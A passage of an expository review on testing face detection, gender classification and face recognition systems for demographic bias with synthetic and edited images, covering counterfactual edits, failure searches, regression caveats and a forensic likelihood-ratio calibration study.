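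The researchers tested two commercial services, IBM and SightEngine, on both face detection and gender classification. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| System and task | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, detection | 8.05 | 16.9 | 7.63 | 3.96 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 2.27 |
| IBM, gender | 8.26 | 9.00 | 2.13 | 20.0 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 0.27 |
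| SightEngine, detection | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| SightEngine, gender | 2.84 | 3.39 | 0.74 | 5.85 | 1.38 | 5.14 | 0.00 |

McDuff and colleagues' claim that both systems failed at significantly higher rates on African and South Asian faces is true of IBM's face detector but not of SightEngine's. IBM's detector missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones, and South Asian faces twice as often. SightEngine's detector missed no Black or South Asian faces. Its only errors were on Northeast Asian faces, at a rate of 0.53%, or about one in 190, so it could have missed just one face. SightEngine's gender classifier made more errors on Black faces than on White ones, but it made the fewest on South Asian faces. Both gender classifiers did worst on Northeast Asian faces.

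It is also surprising that almost all the gender errors here were men classified as women, since *Gender Shades* had found more errors on women. IBM had changed its software in the meantime, which might explain part of the reversal. Another possible cause is the generator. McDuff and colleagues suggest that a fringe, make-up or a lack of facial hair may have misled the classifiers, and a GAN that gives men such features too often would produce these errors even if the classifiers worked well on real men.

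Wrong labels matter more for the more accurate classifier. If 1.75% of the generated faces show a different gender from their label, as online workers found in their check, a perfect classifier would appear to get 1.75% of them wrong. That is more than half of SightEngine's measured error rate of 2.84%.

### Why failure counts are not error rates

A search for failures is designed to oversample the conditions in which the classifier fails. The error rate in real use is the sum of p(c) × m(c) over all conditions, where p(c) is the share of real cases that fall under condition c and m(c) is the error rate under that condition. The error rate in the search is the sum of q(c) × m(c), where q(c) is the share of the search's samples that fall under condition c.

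A search that keeps sampling near its first misses can produce an apparent disparity where none exists. Suppose a detector misses 50% of faces in hard conditions, such as sharply turned heads, and 2% in easy ones, regardless of skin tone. If 10% of each group's real photographs are hard, it misses 6.8% of faces in every group. Now suppose the search finds its first misses on dark-skinned, sharply turned heads and keeps sampling nearby, so that 80% of the dark-skinned heads it tries are in hard conditions, compared with 20% of the light-skinned ones. It will record a miss rate of about 40% for dark skin and 12% for light skin.

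Something like this may have affected the rendered-head experiment. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* reports that differences in skin type and age were apparent after 1,000 samples with Bayesian optimisation but not with random sampling. The paper presents this as an advantage of the search. But random sampling, unlike the search, cannot create a false link between skin and pose, so its failure to show a difference suggests that skin had a small effect compared with pose, or that the search exaggerated the effect. However, the skew was towards darker skin for all four detectors. If the four searches were independent and skin made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. The researchers could have settled the question by rendering each head again in the same pose with a different skin tone.

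The error rates for IBM and SightEngine also appear to come from images that the search chose, 400 in each trial, but the distortion is probably smaller here. The overall rates are averages of the rates for men and women, and they imply that men made up between 51% and 64% of the images, depending on the row. The search therefore slightly favoured men, who produced more errors. Its effect on the group figures depends on how many men it chose within each group, which the table does not show.

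In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) show how far the two measurements can diverge. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text, to test a classifier that recognises dogs. They defined 1,032 combinations of weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, and generated 50 images for each, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. This gave them the classifier's accuracy for every combination, so they could replay different searches and compare the results with the full set of accuracies.

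Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% of combinations after testing 300 to about 400 in total. Because it tried the worst ones first, the average accuracy over the combinations tested started far below the true overall accuracy and reached it only when the search had covered everything. An auditor can use a search to find the failures and a separate random sample to measure how common they are.

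The measured error rate can also depend on how strongly the search steers images toward errors. In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) generate images with a diffusion model and, at every step of noise removal, shift the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error. When they raised the setting that controls the strength of this shift from 0.1 to 50, the same classifier's error rate rose from 6.9% to 73.8%. Above 20, many more of the images no longer showed the intended object. The test counts these images against the classifier, even though the generator is at fault.

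### Later searches

Kapoor also helped create *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a more general tool that lets a tester vary a rendered object's position, background, texture and lighting, and search the combinations for failures. To test whether these failures also occur in real photographs, the researchers chose ten rendered scenes for each of several household objects, five that a classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated the scenes in a physical room and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. If the two had been unrelated, the figure would have been 50%, because half of the chosen renderings were failures.

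Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as hammers and drills, whose reflections are hard to simulate. The test involved no faces, but it shows that the realism gap can vary with an object's surface, and it could also vary with skin tone.

Text-to-image models allow a search over descriptions instead of three-dimensional settings. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched descriptions of people that varied in age, gender, region, hair and background. They tested 1,371 of the 12,150 possible combinations, selected so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. The classifiers correctly labelled most groups as human, but for some groups, including old African men with long hair, they labelled up to 25% of the images "ape".

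Before blaming a classifier for an error like this, an auditor has to establish that the images show what the description asked for. Metzen and colleagues could check this in an experiment with vehicles by comparing two classifiers. One labelled 25% of the images of small orange minivans in a snowy forest as snowploughs, but the other did so for only 1% of the same images, so the minivans must have been recognisable. No similar check exists for people whom the generator cannot depict at all, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss any errors on them.

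All of these searches require a person to decide in advance which attributes to vary. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to a language model, which proposes an attribute that might influence a classifier, generates images with and without it, and revises its hypothesis if the classifier's scores don't match its prediction. The researchers tested it on 130 models in which they had planted a dependence on a known attribute. Its explanations were less accurate when the planted bias ran against a stereotype, as in an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. They suggest that the language model's own biases limited the hypotheses it considered. This kind of automated auditor may therefore be weakest at finding biases that people don't expect.

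*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) starts from the classifier instead. Its tool, Detect, uses a GAN with 9,088 internal controls, many of which affect a single visible feature. Detect finds the controls that most influence the classifier's score and changes them one at a time. A model that can interpret images then judges whether the changed feature is relevant to the task. The researchers tested classifiers that detect eyeglasses with more than 99% accuracy on real photographs. Changing only the eyebrows, the facial expression or the sunlight made the classifiers less confident and sometimes led them to give the wrong answer, even though the glasses had not changed.

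## Changing one attribute at a time in generated faces

A search can show that a face detector misses many dark-skinned faces without showing that skin tone is the reason. To test whether it is, a tester can change the skin tone of one face, keep everything else the same and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This is an experiment because the tester sets the attribute. Comparing existing photographs is observational, and because of possible confounders it can establish a correlation but not a cause.

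Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that this weakness affects the photographs behind *Gender Shades*, which show members of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. Very few of the men have long hair, and short hair is more common among the dark-skinned women than among the light-skinned ones. A gender classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man would therefore make more errors on dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin tone. Its developer might then collect more photographs of dark-skinned women, when the classifier actually needs photographs of short-haired women of every skin tone.

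### Recolouring real photographs

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) were the first to test this, and they did it by editing real photographs. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, they rebuilt the parliamentarians' collection with 1,204 images and ran IBM's gender classifier on it. The classifier correctly classified 98.5% of light-skinned women, 82.5% of dark-skinned women and more than 99% of men.

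Skin tones in these photographs differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so the researchers could change skin tone by changing brightness. One method shifted the skin's brightness by a constant amount. A slower method, with more natural-looking results, reshaped the whole range of brightness values in the skin to match another person's.

Lightening the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women corrected the classifier's answer for 5 of them with the constant shift and 9 with the slower, more realistic method. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the constant shift and 2 with the slower method. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. With the slower method, the effect is small but probably not zero, since the 95% confidence interval for the average change in dark-skinned women's scores excluded zero. The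 nine women whose answers were corrected are 4% of the group, equal to about a quarter of the 16-point gap in accuracy between dark-skinned and light-skinned women.

The team then labelled the women's hair by hand:

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The classifier did worse on women with short hair than on women with long hair, for both skin types. But it also did worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women with the same hair length. On these figures, giving the dark-skinned women the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women would raise the classifier's accuracy on them by only about 4 points, leaving most of the gap.

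The researchers couldn't change hair length convincingly in a photograph, so they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The gap persisted, with one of these classifiers correctly classifying 66% of dark-skinned women and 81% of light-skinned women. The researchers concluded that hair was not the cause either, and suggested differences in lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up. However, a classifier that never sees hair has to rely on the face, so this experiment does not show how much IBM's classifier relied on hair.

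### Finding an attribute's direction in latent space

GANs made it possible to edit attributes of a face, such as hair length. A GAN generates each face from a list of numbers called a latent code, and moving this code in the direction that corresponds to an attribute changes that attribute in the image.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* to test a classifier that detects smiling. They trained a GAN on celebrity photographs, and a second network to estimate a photograph's latent code. To find the direction for heavy make-up, for example, they fitted a flat boundary between the codes of 800 faces with heavy make-up and 800 without it. The attribute's direction, d, is perpendicular to this boundary. Adding d to the code z of any face should add make-up, and subtracting it should remove some.

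They measured the classifier's sensitivity to the attribute as

S = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

where G turns a code into an image and f is the classifier's score, from 0 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". Changing a face's age, hair colour, stubble or make-up left its expression the same to the researchers' eyes, but sometimes reversed the classifier's answer.

Denton and colleagues point out that S may be large because the classifier responds to make-up, or because the edit changed something else that the classifier responds to. In their GAN, adding make-up often changed the hair as well.

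### Building grids of eight faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to reduce these side effects and to measure the ones that remained. They varied skin tone, hair length and gender together, using StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr:

1. Generate 5,000 random faces and pay people to rate each one's skin tone, hair length, gender, age, facial hair, make-up and smile, and how fake it looks.
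2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the ratings from the latent code. This gives the attribute's direction.
3. Adjust the directions so that moving along one does not change the predicted value of the others.
4. Pick a random code and move it to a point where the models for skin tone, hair length and gender all predict a neutral value.
5. From there, step both ways along each of the three directions. The two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders make a grid of eight faces.
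6. Repeat this 1,000 times and have people rate all 8,000 faces.

A two-dimensional example shows how the adjustment in step 3 works. Suppose the direction for hair length is (1, 0) and the direction for gender is (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the gender score by 0.6. Subtracting the part of the hair direction that points along the gender direction leaves (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Moving in this new direction doesn't change the gender score, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, but the code must move 1.25 times as far for the same change in hair length. Before the adjustment, shortening the hair in StyleGAN2 also made faces look more masculine, and the adjustment removed this visible side effect.

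Five people answered each question about each image. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. The researchers used these ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as the true labels. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man.

They then discarded images that looked fake or fell between two categories, such as faces with medium skin tone. They also dropped children and teenagers, because the parliamentarians are all adults. This left 5,335 of the 8,000 images. Losing a third broke up many of the grids, so they compared groups of faces instead of the eight members of each grid.

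### Estimating the effect of each attribute

If the grids were perfect, the effect of dark skin would simply be the error rate on dark-skinned faces minus the error rate on light-skinned ones. Because the edits still had side effects, the researchers used a regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute while adjusting for the others:

e_i = β_0 + Σ_j β_j × x_ij + noise

Here e_i is the classifier's error on image i, and x_ij is 1 if the image has attribute j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β_j estimates how much the error changes, on average, when attribute j is present and the other attributes stay the same. It can be read as a causal effect only under three conditions:

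- The effects of the attributes roughly add up, as the formula assumes.
- The regression includes every relevant attribute, so there are no hidden confounders.
- The regression leaves out anything that attribute j itself influences, because that would absorb part of j's effect.

Balakrishnan and colleagues say that an experimenter can never be sure of meeting these conditions. Their own regression probably breaks the last one for gender, because it includes beards and make-up, which the generator tends to change along with gender. The coefficient for gender therefore leaves out whatever the classifier learns from beards and make-up.

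Because an error can only lie between 0 and 1, they used the logistic version of the formula, in which β_j is the change in the log odds of an error. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate from 10% to 23%.

### Skin tone, hair length and the parliamentarians

The team tested two gender classifiers of the same design. One was trained on CelebA, a large and unbalanced collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, a collection meant to be more balanced. On the parliamentarians' photographs, both made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, as the commercial programs in *Gender Shades* had.

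On the generated faces, both classifiers still made more errors on women than on men. But among women with the same hair length, skin tone made no consistent difference. Short-haired women had higher error rates than long-haired women, while hair length made almost no difference for men. In the regression, which had 17 yes/no variables, the presence or absence of a beard had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and make-up. Age groups and facial expressions came next, and dark and light skin came last, with negligible effects. The chart of these coefficients runs from −1.5 to 1.5, and a coefficient of 1.5 would multiply the odds of an error by about 4.5.

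Balakrishnan and colleagues call the two methods "fundamentally at odds" on what causes the bias. They recommend training on more images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and on more images of children and teenagers.

Both results can be true, however, because the studies measure different things. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women wrong and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. Given the share of short-haired women that Muthukumar and colleagues counted in each group, it would misclassify 15.8% of dark-skinned women and 11.9% of light-skinned women. Skin tone doesn't affect this classifier's predictions, but dark-skinned women in this population still get worse service. The observational study measures that disparity correctly, and the experiment helps to explain it.

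Hair length is probably not the whole explanation, though. IBM's classifier did worse on dark-skinned women in real photographs even when hair length was the same. The two teams also seem to have defined short hair differently. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentarians' photographs had short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%. African and Scandinavian parliamentarians differ in facial structure and perhaps in make-up, and changing the skin tone of a generated face is not meant to change either. StyleGAN2 also tended to produce faces that looked Caucasian. The grids are therefore good evidence that the two classifiers were not reacting to skin colour itself, but weaker evidence that they worked equally well on African and European women.

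### From gender classification to face recognition

Gender classification and face recognition are different tasks, but their errors are related. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) cites a finding that images with the wrong predicted gender are more likely to be involved in false non-matches and less likely in false matches. Testing a face recogniser on generated faces raises a new problem, because the people in the images don't exist and so there is no fact about whether two images show the same person.

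Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, asked people to judge faces they had generated. They created 1,000 random faces with EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions, and selected 100 that were realistic and varied. They edited each one into six versions, so that it looked like a man and a woman of each of three races (White, Black and East Asian). This gave them 600 imaginary people. They then made 16 more images of each person, changing only the pose, lighting, age or expression, for a total of 10,200 images.

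From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. A pair counted as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less, on a scale from 0 (same person) to 1 (different people). These judgments and the ratings of single images totaled 555,000 human labels.

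The team tested three publicly available face recognition models. All three were more accurate on White faces than on Black or East Asian ones. When the pose varied, all three showed significant differences by race, and one did much worse on Black women than on the other groups. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Differences between men and women were less consistent. The models were also much worse at telling apart two people of the same race and gender than two people from different groups.

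These results do not contradict the earlier finding about skin tone, because the task is different and the editing changes everything the generator associates with a race, including face shape.

The test is too small to measure the low false match rates that matter in practice. After the researchers removed unrealistic images, 35,406 pairs of different people remained. Dividing them among six groups and four kinds of variation leaves about 1,500 pairs for each curve. At a false match rate of 1 in 16,000, the expected number of false matches among 1,500 pairs is about 0.1. The test can therefore compare groups only at much higher error rates, and the gaps between groups might be larger or smaller at the strict thresholds many real systems use.

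### Newer image generators

Diffusion models have since given testers more ways to edit a face. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and Das Gupta (2025) use a GAN to keep a face's identity constant and a diffusion model to change its pose, expression and lighting. They made 10,000 faces, divided evenly among five demographic groups, to find out which of these factors drives errors in face recognition.

Editing a real photograph avoids generating the whole picture. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. They used a Google image model to give each person ten combinations of race and gender, keeping the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same. They showed the resulting 480 images to five models that accept pictures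 and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one task, the models had to say which of two versions of the same photograph showed the higher earner. They tended to choose men over women, and they rarely chose Black women. In about 79% of the comparisons between two groups, Gemini almost always chose the same group. When asked whom they would feel safer approaching, the models tended to choose women.

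Gemini's preferences may still have been weak, because even a very slight preference can decide every comparison when a model must choose between two pictures that differ only in the face. In another task, the models saw one picture at a time and chose a salary bracket. Chen and colleagues measured how far the answers for each group departed from the overall pattern, and compared Gemini's results with those on an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs. The figure for Black people was 3.9 on the edited photographs and 19.4 on the uncontrolled ones, and for men it was 4.7 and 11.7. This fits the claim that clothing and background inflate observational measurements, although the two collections may differ in other ways. On education, however, the figures for some racial groups were higher on the edited photographs.

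Chen and colleagues write that, even with this much control, the edits may also have changed a person's apparent age or expression, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of race and gender. They also write that their results are specific to this way of editing.

### Edits that change more than one attribute

The most obvious objection to the causal claim is that changing one attribute can unintentionally change others, and Balakrishnan and colleagues give two examples from their own images. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which makes it easier to see that he is a man. They think this is why long hair did not seem to cause errors on men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman also tended to add earrings.

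The researchers reply that people can label the side effects, and the regression can then adjust for them. This works for beards, which the raters had labelled. But they noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings, so the regression could not adjust for those. Earrings may have helped the classifiers to recognise dark-skinned women in particular, which would hide the disparity that the experiment failed to find.

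*DoubleGen* (2025) tries to correct for confounders while training the generator. An ordinary model trained on photographs of smiling people also learns whatever else is common among them. DoubleGen instead aims to generate the faces that would result if everyone smiled. It relies on recorded attributes such as age, hair colour and glasses, so an unrecorded attribute could still bias the generated faces.

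Editing by text prompt is less precise. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight text-to-image models and found that asking for negative emotions produced more male-looking faces. A tester who used such prompts to study the effect of expression would also change the gender mix.

It is also not always clear which changes count as side effects. When Denton and colleagues made faces older, the hair often changed colour or receded, which they considered appropriate. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), the researcher makes such decisions explicit by drawing a diagram of which attributes cause which others. The generator then changes an attribute together with its consequences. Tested this way, a classifier that rates attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces. Researchers who drew different diagrams could get different results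 from the same classifier.

Even an edit that changes only one attribute may have a different effect on generated faces than on real ones. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) studies programs that score how appealing an image is. It changes the lightness of the skin pixels directly, which leaves the pose and composition untouched. On faces from the diffusion model SDXL, skin lightness seemed to have a strong effect on the scores (−0.211). On real photographs, the effect was much weaker and in the opposite direction (+0.032). An auditor who used only generated faces would have measured a real effect but drawn the wrong conclusion about how the programs score photographs of people.

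### Human raters as the standard of truth

Raters can be biased too. If they share a classifier's bias, such as mistaking short-haired women for men, their answers can hide it, just as prejudiced labels in real records can. Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that they meant to measure only how a face appears to a casual observer, and that raters mostly agreed with one another. But agreement shows only that the ratings are consistent, since raters who all shared a stereotype would agree just as much.

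Identity is harder to judge than hair length. People are generally better at recognising faces from their own demographic group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. They found no significant differences between groups in how similar the raters judged the pairs to be. They describe the raters as consistent, but the typical standard deviation for each pair was about 0.3. If the five answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are 0.25 apart, so raters commonly disagreed by more than one step.

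This disagreement matters because of the 0.3 cutoff. A pair with an average of 0.5, meaning the raters were unsure, counts as two different people. If a recogniser matches them, that counts as a false match, even if the generator was supposed to show one person twice. If the edits distort Black faces more often than White ones, such cases would make the recogniser look biased. Liang and colleagues found the same overall trend with other cutoffs, so the cutoff alone is less likely to have produced the result. They suggest also giving raters pairs of real photographs, where the right answer is known.

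### Whether race and gender are separable attributes

A deeper objection is that it may not be possible to change race or gender while holding everything else fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticise modularity, the assumption in causal models that each link between cause and effect can change without disturbing the others. They compare sex to being Catholic. It makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, because these are part of what being Catholic means rather than separate effects of it. In the same way, they argue, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status.

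Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within individual departments. The usual causal analysis treats the choice of department as separate from sex, so that an analyst can hold it constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of some subjects with men is part of the social meaning of sex, and part of what makes discrimination wrong.

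Hair length has a similar role in the experiment with generated faces. If a classifier makes more errors on short-haired women, and short hair is more common among Black women, holding hair length constant removes the racial disparity from the results. This is useful to a developer choosing new training images, but it may remove part of what someone wants to measure when asking whether the classifier treats Black women worse.

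Denton and colleagues answer that they edit visible features, such as a beard, rather than social groups. A beard may be correlated with gender, but it doesn't define a person's gender or follow from it. They declined to edit gender because the result would only reproduce the features that distinguish men from women in celebrity photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues did edit gender, which they define as the gender an observer perceives.

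These replies succeed by narrowing the claim. The objection does not refute the causal claim that darkening the skin in these images does not increase the classifier's errors, but it does not follow from that claim that the classifier is not biased against Black women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can change one feature of one individual and observe how a decision-maker responds, but they deny that this isolates the effect of the social category.

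Experiments that edit race as a whole are more exposed to this objection. Liang and colleagues used an existing classifier to label 100,000 generated faces by race and gender, then used those labels to find the directions for editing. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this shortcut because the classifier's own biases could affect the edits. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Google's image model determined how the same person would look as a member of another race. The Liang and Chen experiments can show that the whole set of changes affects the system under test, but not which change is responsible, and another model might have produced a different set.

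## Do tests on synthetic data agree with tests on real data?

Few researchers have measured how much the realism gap distorts a test for bias, which requires running the same classifier on synthetic and real examples from each group and comparing the errors.

### How distortion changes a measured gap

Suppose a classifier's true error rates on groups A and B are e_A and e_B, and that using synthetic images instead of real ones adds δ_A to the first rate and δ_B to the second. Either amount can be negative, if the synthetic images are easier to classify. The gap on synthetic images is then

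(e_B + δ_B) − (e_A + δ_A) = (e_B − e_A) + (δ_B − δ_A)

Distortion cancels out only if both groups share it. The table shows what can happen to a classifier with true error rates of 5% and 10%.

| Test images | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Synthetic, δ_A = 3 and δ_B = 3 | 8% | 13% | 5 |
| Synthetic, δ_A = 1 and δ_B = 5 | 6% | 15% | 9 |
| Synthetic, δ_A = 4 and δ_B = −1 | 9% | 9% | 0 |

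If synthetic data shifts both groups' error rates by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same but the ratio changes. In the second row, the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's falls from 2 to 1.6. This matters for face recognition, where researchers usually compare groups by ratio.

Generating more synthetic images reduces random error but leaves the distortion δ unchanged. A real test set that represents the group fairly has no distortion, but its measured error rate has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of images. If p is 10% and n is 100, the standard error is 3 points, so a large synthetic set with a distortion of 3 points is about as accurate as 100 real images. With fewer real images, the synthetic set is more accurate. The crossover is at n = p(1 − p)/δ², which for the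 same error rate gives 900 images for a distortion of 1 point and 9 for a distortion of 10 points.

If a hospital estimates a classifier's error rate from 40 X-rays of women over 80, the estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a synthetic test with a 3-point distortion would be more accurate on average. But the hospital doesn't know the distortion. To measure it, the hospital would have to compare the synthetic error rate with the real one, which it can estimate only from those 40 X-rays.

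The usual margin of error doesn't account for differences between synthetic and real data. If the classifier gets 13% of 4,000 synthetic X-rays wrong, the margin of error gives a range of 12% to 14%, which excludes the true error rate of 10%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical analysis more generally. Synthetic data come from an estimate of the real distribution, and the standard formulas ignore the uncertainty in that estimate.

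### Facial landmarks: the same direction but different sizes

Shadmi, Laserson and Elbaz (2021), in *Using Synthetic Images To Uncover Population Biases In Facial Landmarks Detection*, compared results on real and synthetic images for DLIB, a program that locates points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. They ran it on two large collections of real photographs and on 5,520 synthetic faces from Datagen, which sells synthetic images and employed all three researchers. The error is the average distance between the program's points and the correct ones, as a percentage of the size of the face. The table shows the differences in error between groups, in percentage points.

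| Comparison | CelebA (real) | FFHQ-Aging (real) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old minus young | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Men minus women | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Beard minus no beard | 0.50 | no labels | 1.00 |
| Black skin minus white skin | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

Every difference has the same direction on real and synthetic faces, and Shadmi and colleagues conclude that synthetic faces can uncover a model's real weaknesses. The sizes of the differences agree much less well. The synthetic gap is 1.5 to 2 times the CelebA gap for the first three comparisons, but more than six times the CelebA gap for skin colour. DLIB's error was about 3% higher on black skin than on white skin in CelebA, and 22% higher on the synthetic faces. A developer with only the synthetic results would treat skin colour as being as urgent as age, although it had the smallest effect of the four on CelebA.

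The agreement on direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested only one detector and four attributes, two of which (being a man and having a beard) overlap.

### A forensic test with 4,991 synthetic people

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) is a much larger comparison. Zeno Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where examiners compare faces from surveillance cameras with photographs of suspects. Courts want to know how strong such evidence is, and a laboratory can express this as a likelihood ratio (LR):

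LR = probability of this similarity score if the images show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people

An LR of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the suspect is the person in the image, based on the other evidence, by 1,000. If those odds were 1 to 10,000, they become 1 to 10, so an LR of 1,000 does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be the person in the image than not to be.

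To convert scores to likelihood ratios (LRs), a laboratory calibrates the recogniser on pairs of images that it knows show the same person or different people. Suppose that a certain score occurs in 20% of same-person pairs and 0.1% of different-person pairs in a mixed population. The LR is then 200. If, within one group, the score still occurs in 20% of same-person pairs but in 0.2% of different-person pairs, the correct LR for that group is 100. A single calibration overstates the evidence against the group's members by a factor of two.

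Few databases have enough people from each group under surveillance conditions to check for bias, so Geradts generated synthetic people. The descriptions covered 18 ancestry groups, such as West African, South Asian and Northern European, both genders and five age bands. Image generators made a passport photograph from each description, and another model filtered out photographs that did not match. Geradts also removed people whom a face recogniser rated too similar to someone else, which left 4,991. An image editor placed each person in 13 everyday scenes, and a program degraded the results into surveillance stills, some with faces only about 32 pixels wide. Geradts also simulated video clips from six types of camera. Seven open-source recognisers and a commercial one used in forensic practice compared 689,484 pairs. When a pair showed two different people, they always had the same ancestry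 and gender.

The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On surveillance stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate (FMR), and European faces had almost no false matches. Differences in image quality, age and accessories explained little of this. For 15 of the 18 groups, the deviation from the average was in the same direction in all seven recognisers with complete results. The most accurate recogniser on the stills had the largest differences between groups on video.

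Geradts then compared LRs from one shared calibration with LRs from a separate calibration for each group. Relative to the average group, the shared calibration multiplied the LRs of Indonesian faces by about 2.1 and those of Northern European faces by about 0.4. Evidence that should have an LR of 1,000 would therefore get about 2,100 for an Indonesian face and about 390 for a Northern European face, a more than fivefold difference. On the base-10 logarithmic scale that Geradts uses, the difference is about 0.75.

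### How much of the effect came from the generator

A generator that makes the members of one group look too much alike will cause extra false matches in that group, which a tester could mistake for a fault in the recogniser. Geradts found this problem in the synthetic set. For one generator, the filter removed 70% of West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of Northern European ones. Across groups, uniformity correlated with the false match rate at 0.71. The excess uniformity relative to real faces was about twice as large in the synthetic non-white groups as in the white groups.

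In the notation above, δ is larger for non-white faces, so the synthetic test probably exaggerates the disparity. The filter has the opposite effect because it removes the most similar faces, and more of them from the most uniform groups. Nobody knows how much the two effects cancel out.

To see how much the generator mattered, Geradts gave the same 1,008 descriptions to Qwen-Image, one of the original generators, and to a different one, FLUX.2 klein. Depending on the recogniser, the spread in LRs was 0.70 to 0.94 with Qwen-Image and 0.37 to 0.48 with FLUX, about half as large. But 40% of the FLUX faces were near-duplicates. After Geradts removed these, 593 people remained in both sets. For them, the spread was 0.83 to 1.00 with Qwen-Image and 0.52 to 0.65 with FLUX, about a third smaller.

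Geradts concludes that the size of the measured bias depends on the generator but that its direction does not. The claim about direction is less secure. One way to check it is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the groups in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When groups were ranked by how alike the faces within them are, the correlation between synthetic and real faces was 0.75 to 0.82 for Qwen-Image but only 0.36 to 0.46 for FLUX. An auditor using only FLUX would have had a poor guide to which groups were most at risk.

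### Checking the direction group by group

Geradts checked the synthetic results against three collections of real photographs. One of them, FairFace, provided 65,351 adult faces but no identities, so Geradts could use it only to count false matches. With the commercial recogniser, the false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times that of the median group, compared with 1.0 times for Black faces and 0.3 times for White faces. The rank correlation between the groups' false match rates on synthetic and real faces was 0.75 for the edited scenes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.93, and 0.57 for surveillance stills.

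The other two collections, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), have identity labels. The table gives averages over six open-source recognisers. The false match rate (FMR) is scaled so that 1 is the average of the four groups. A positive likelihood ratio (LR) shift means that the shared calibration overstates the evidence compared with the average group.

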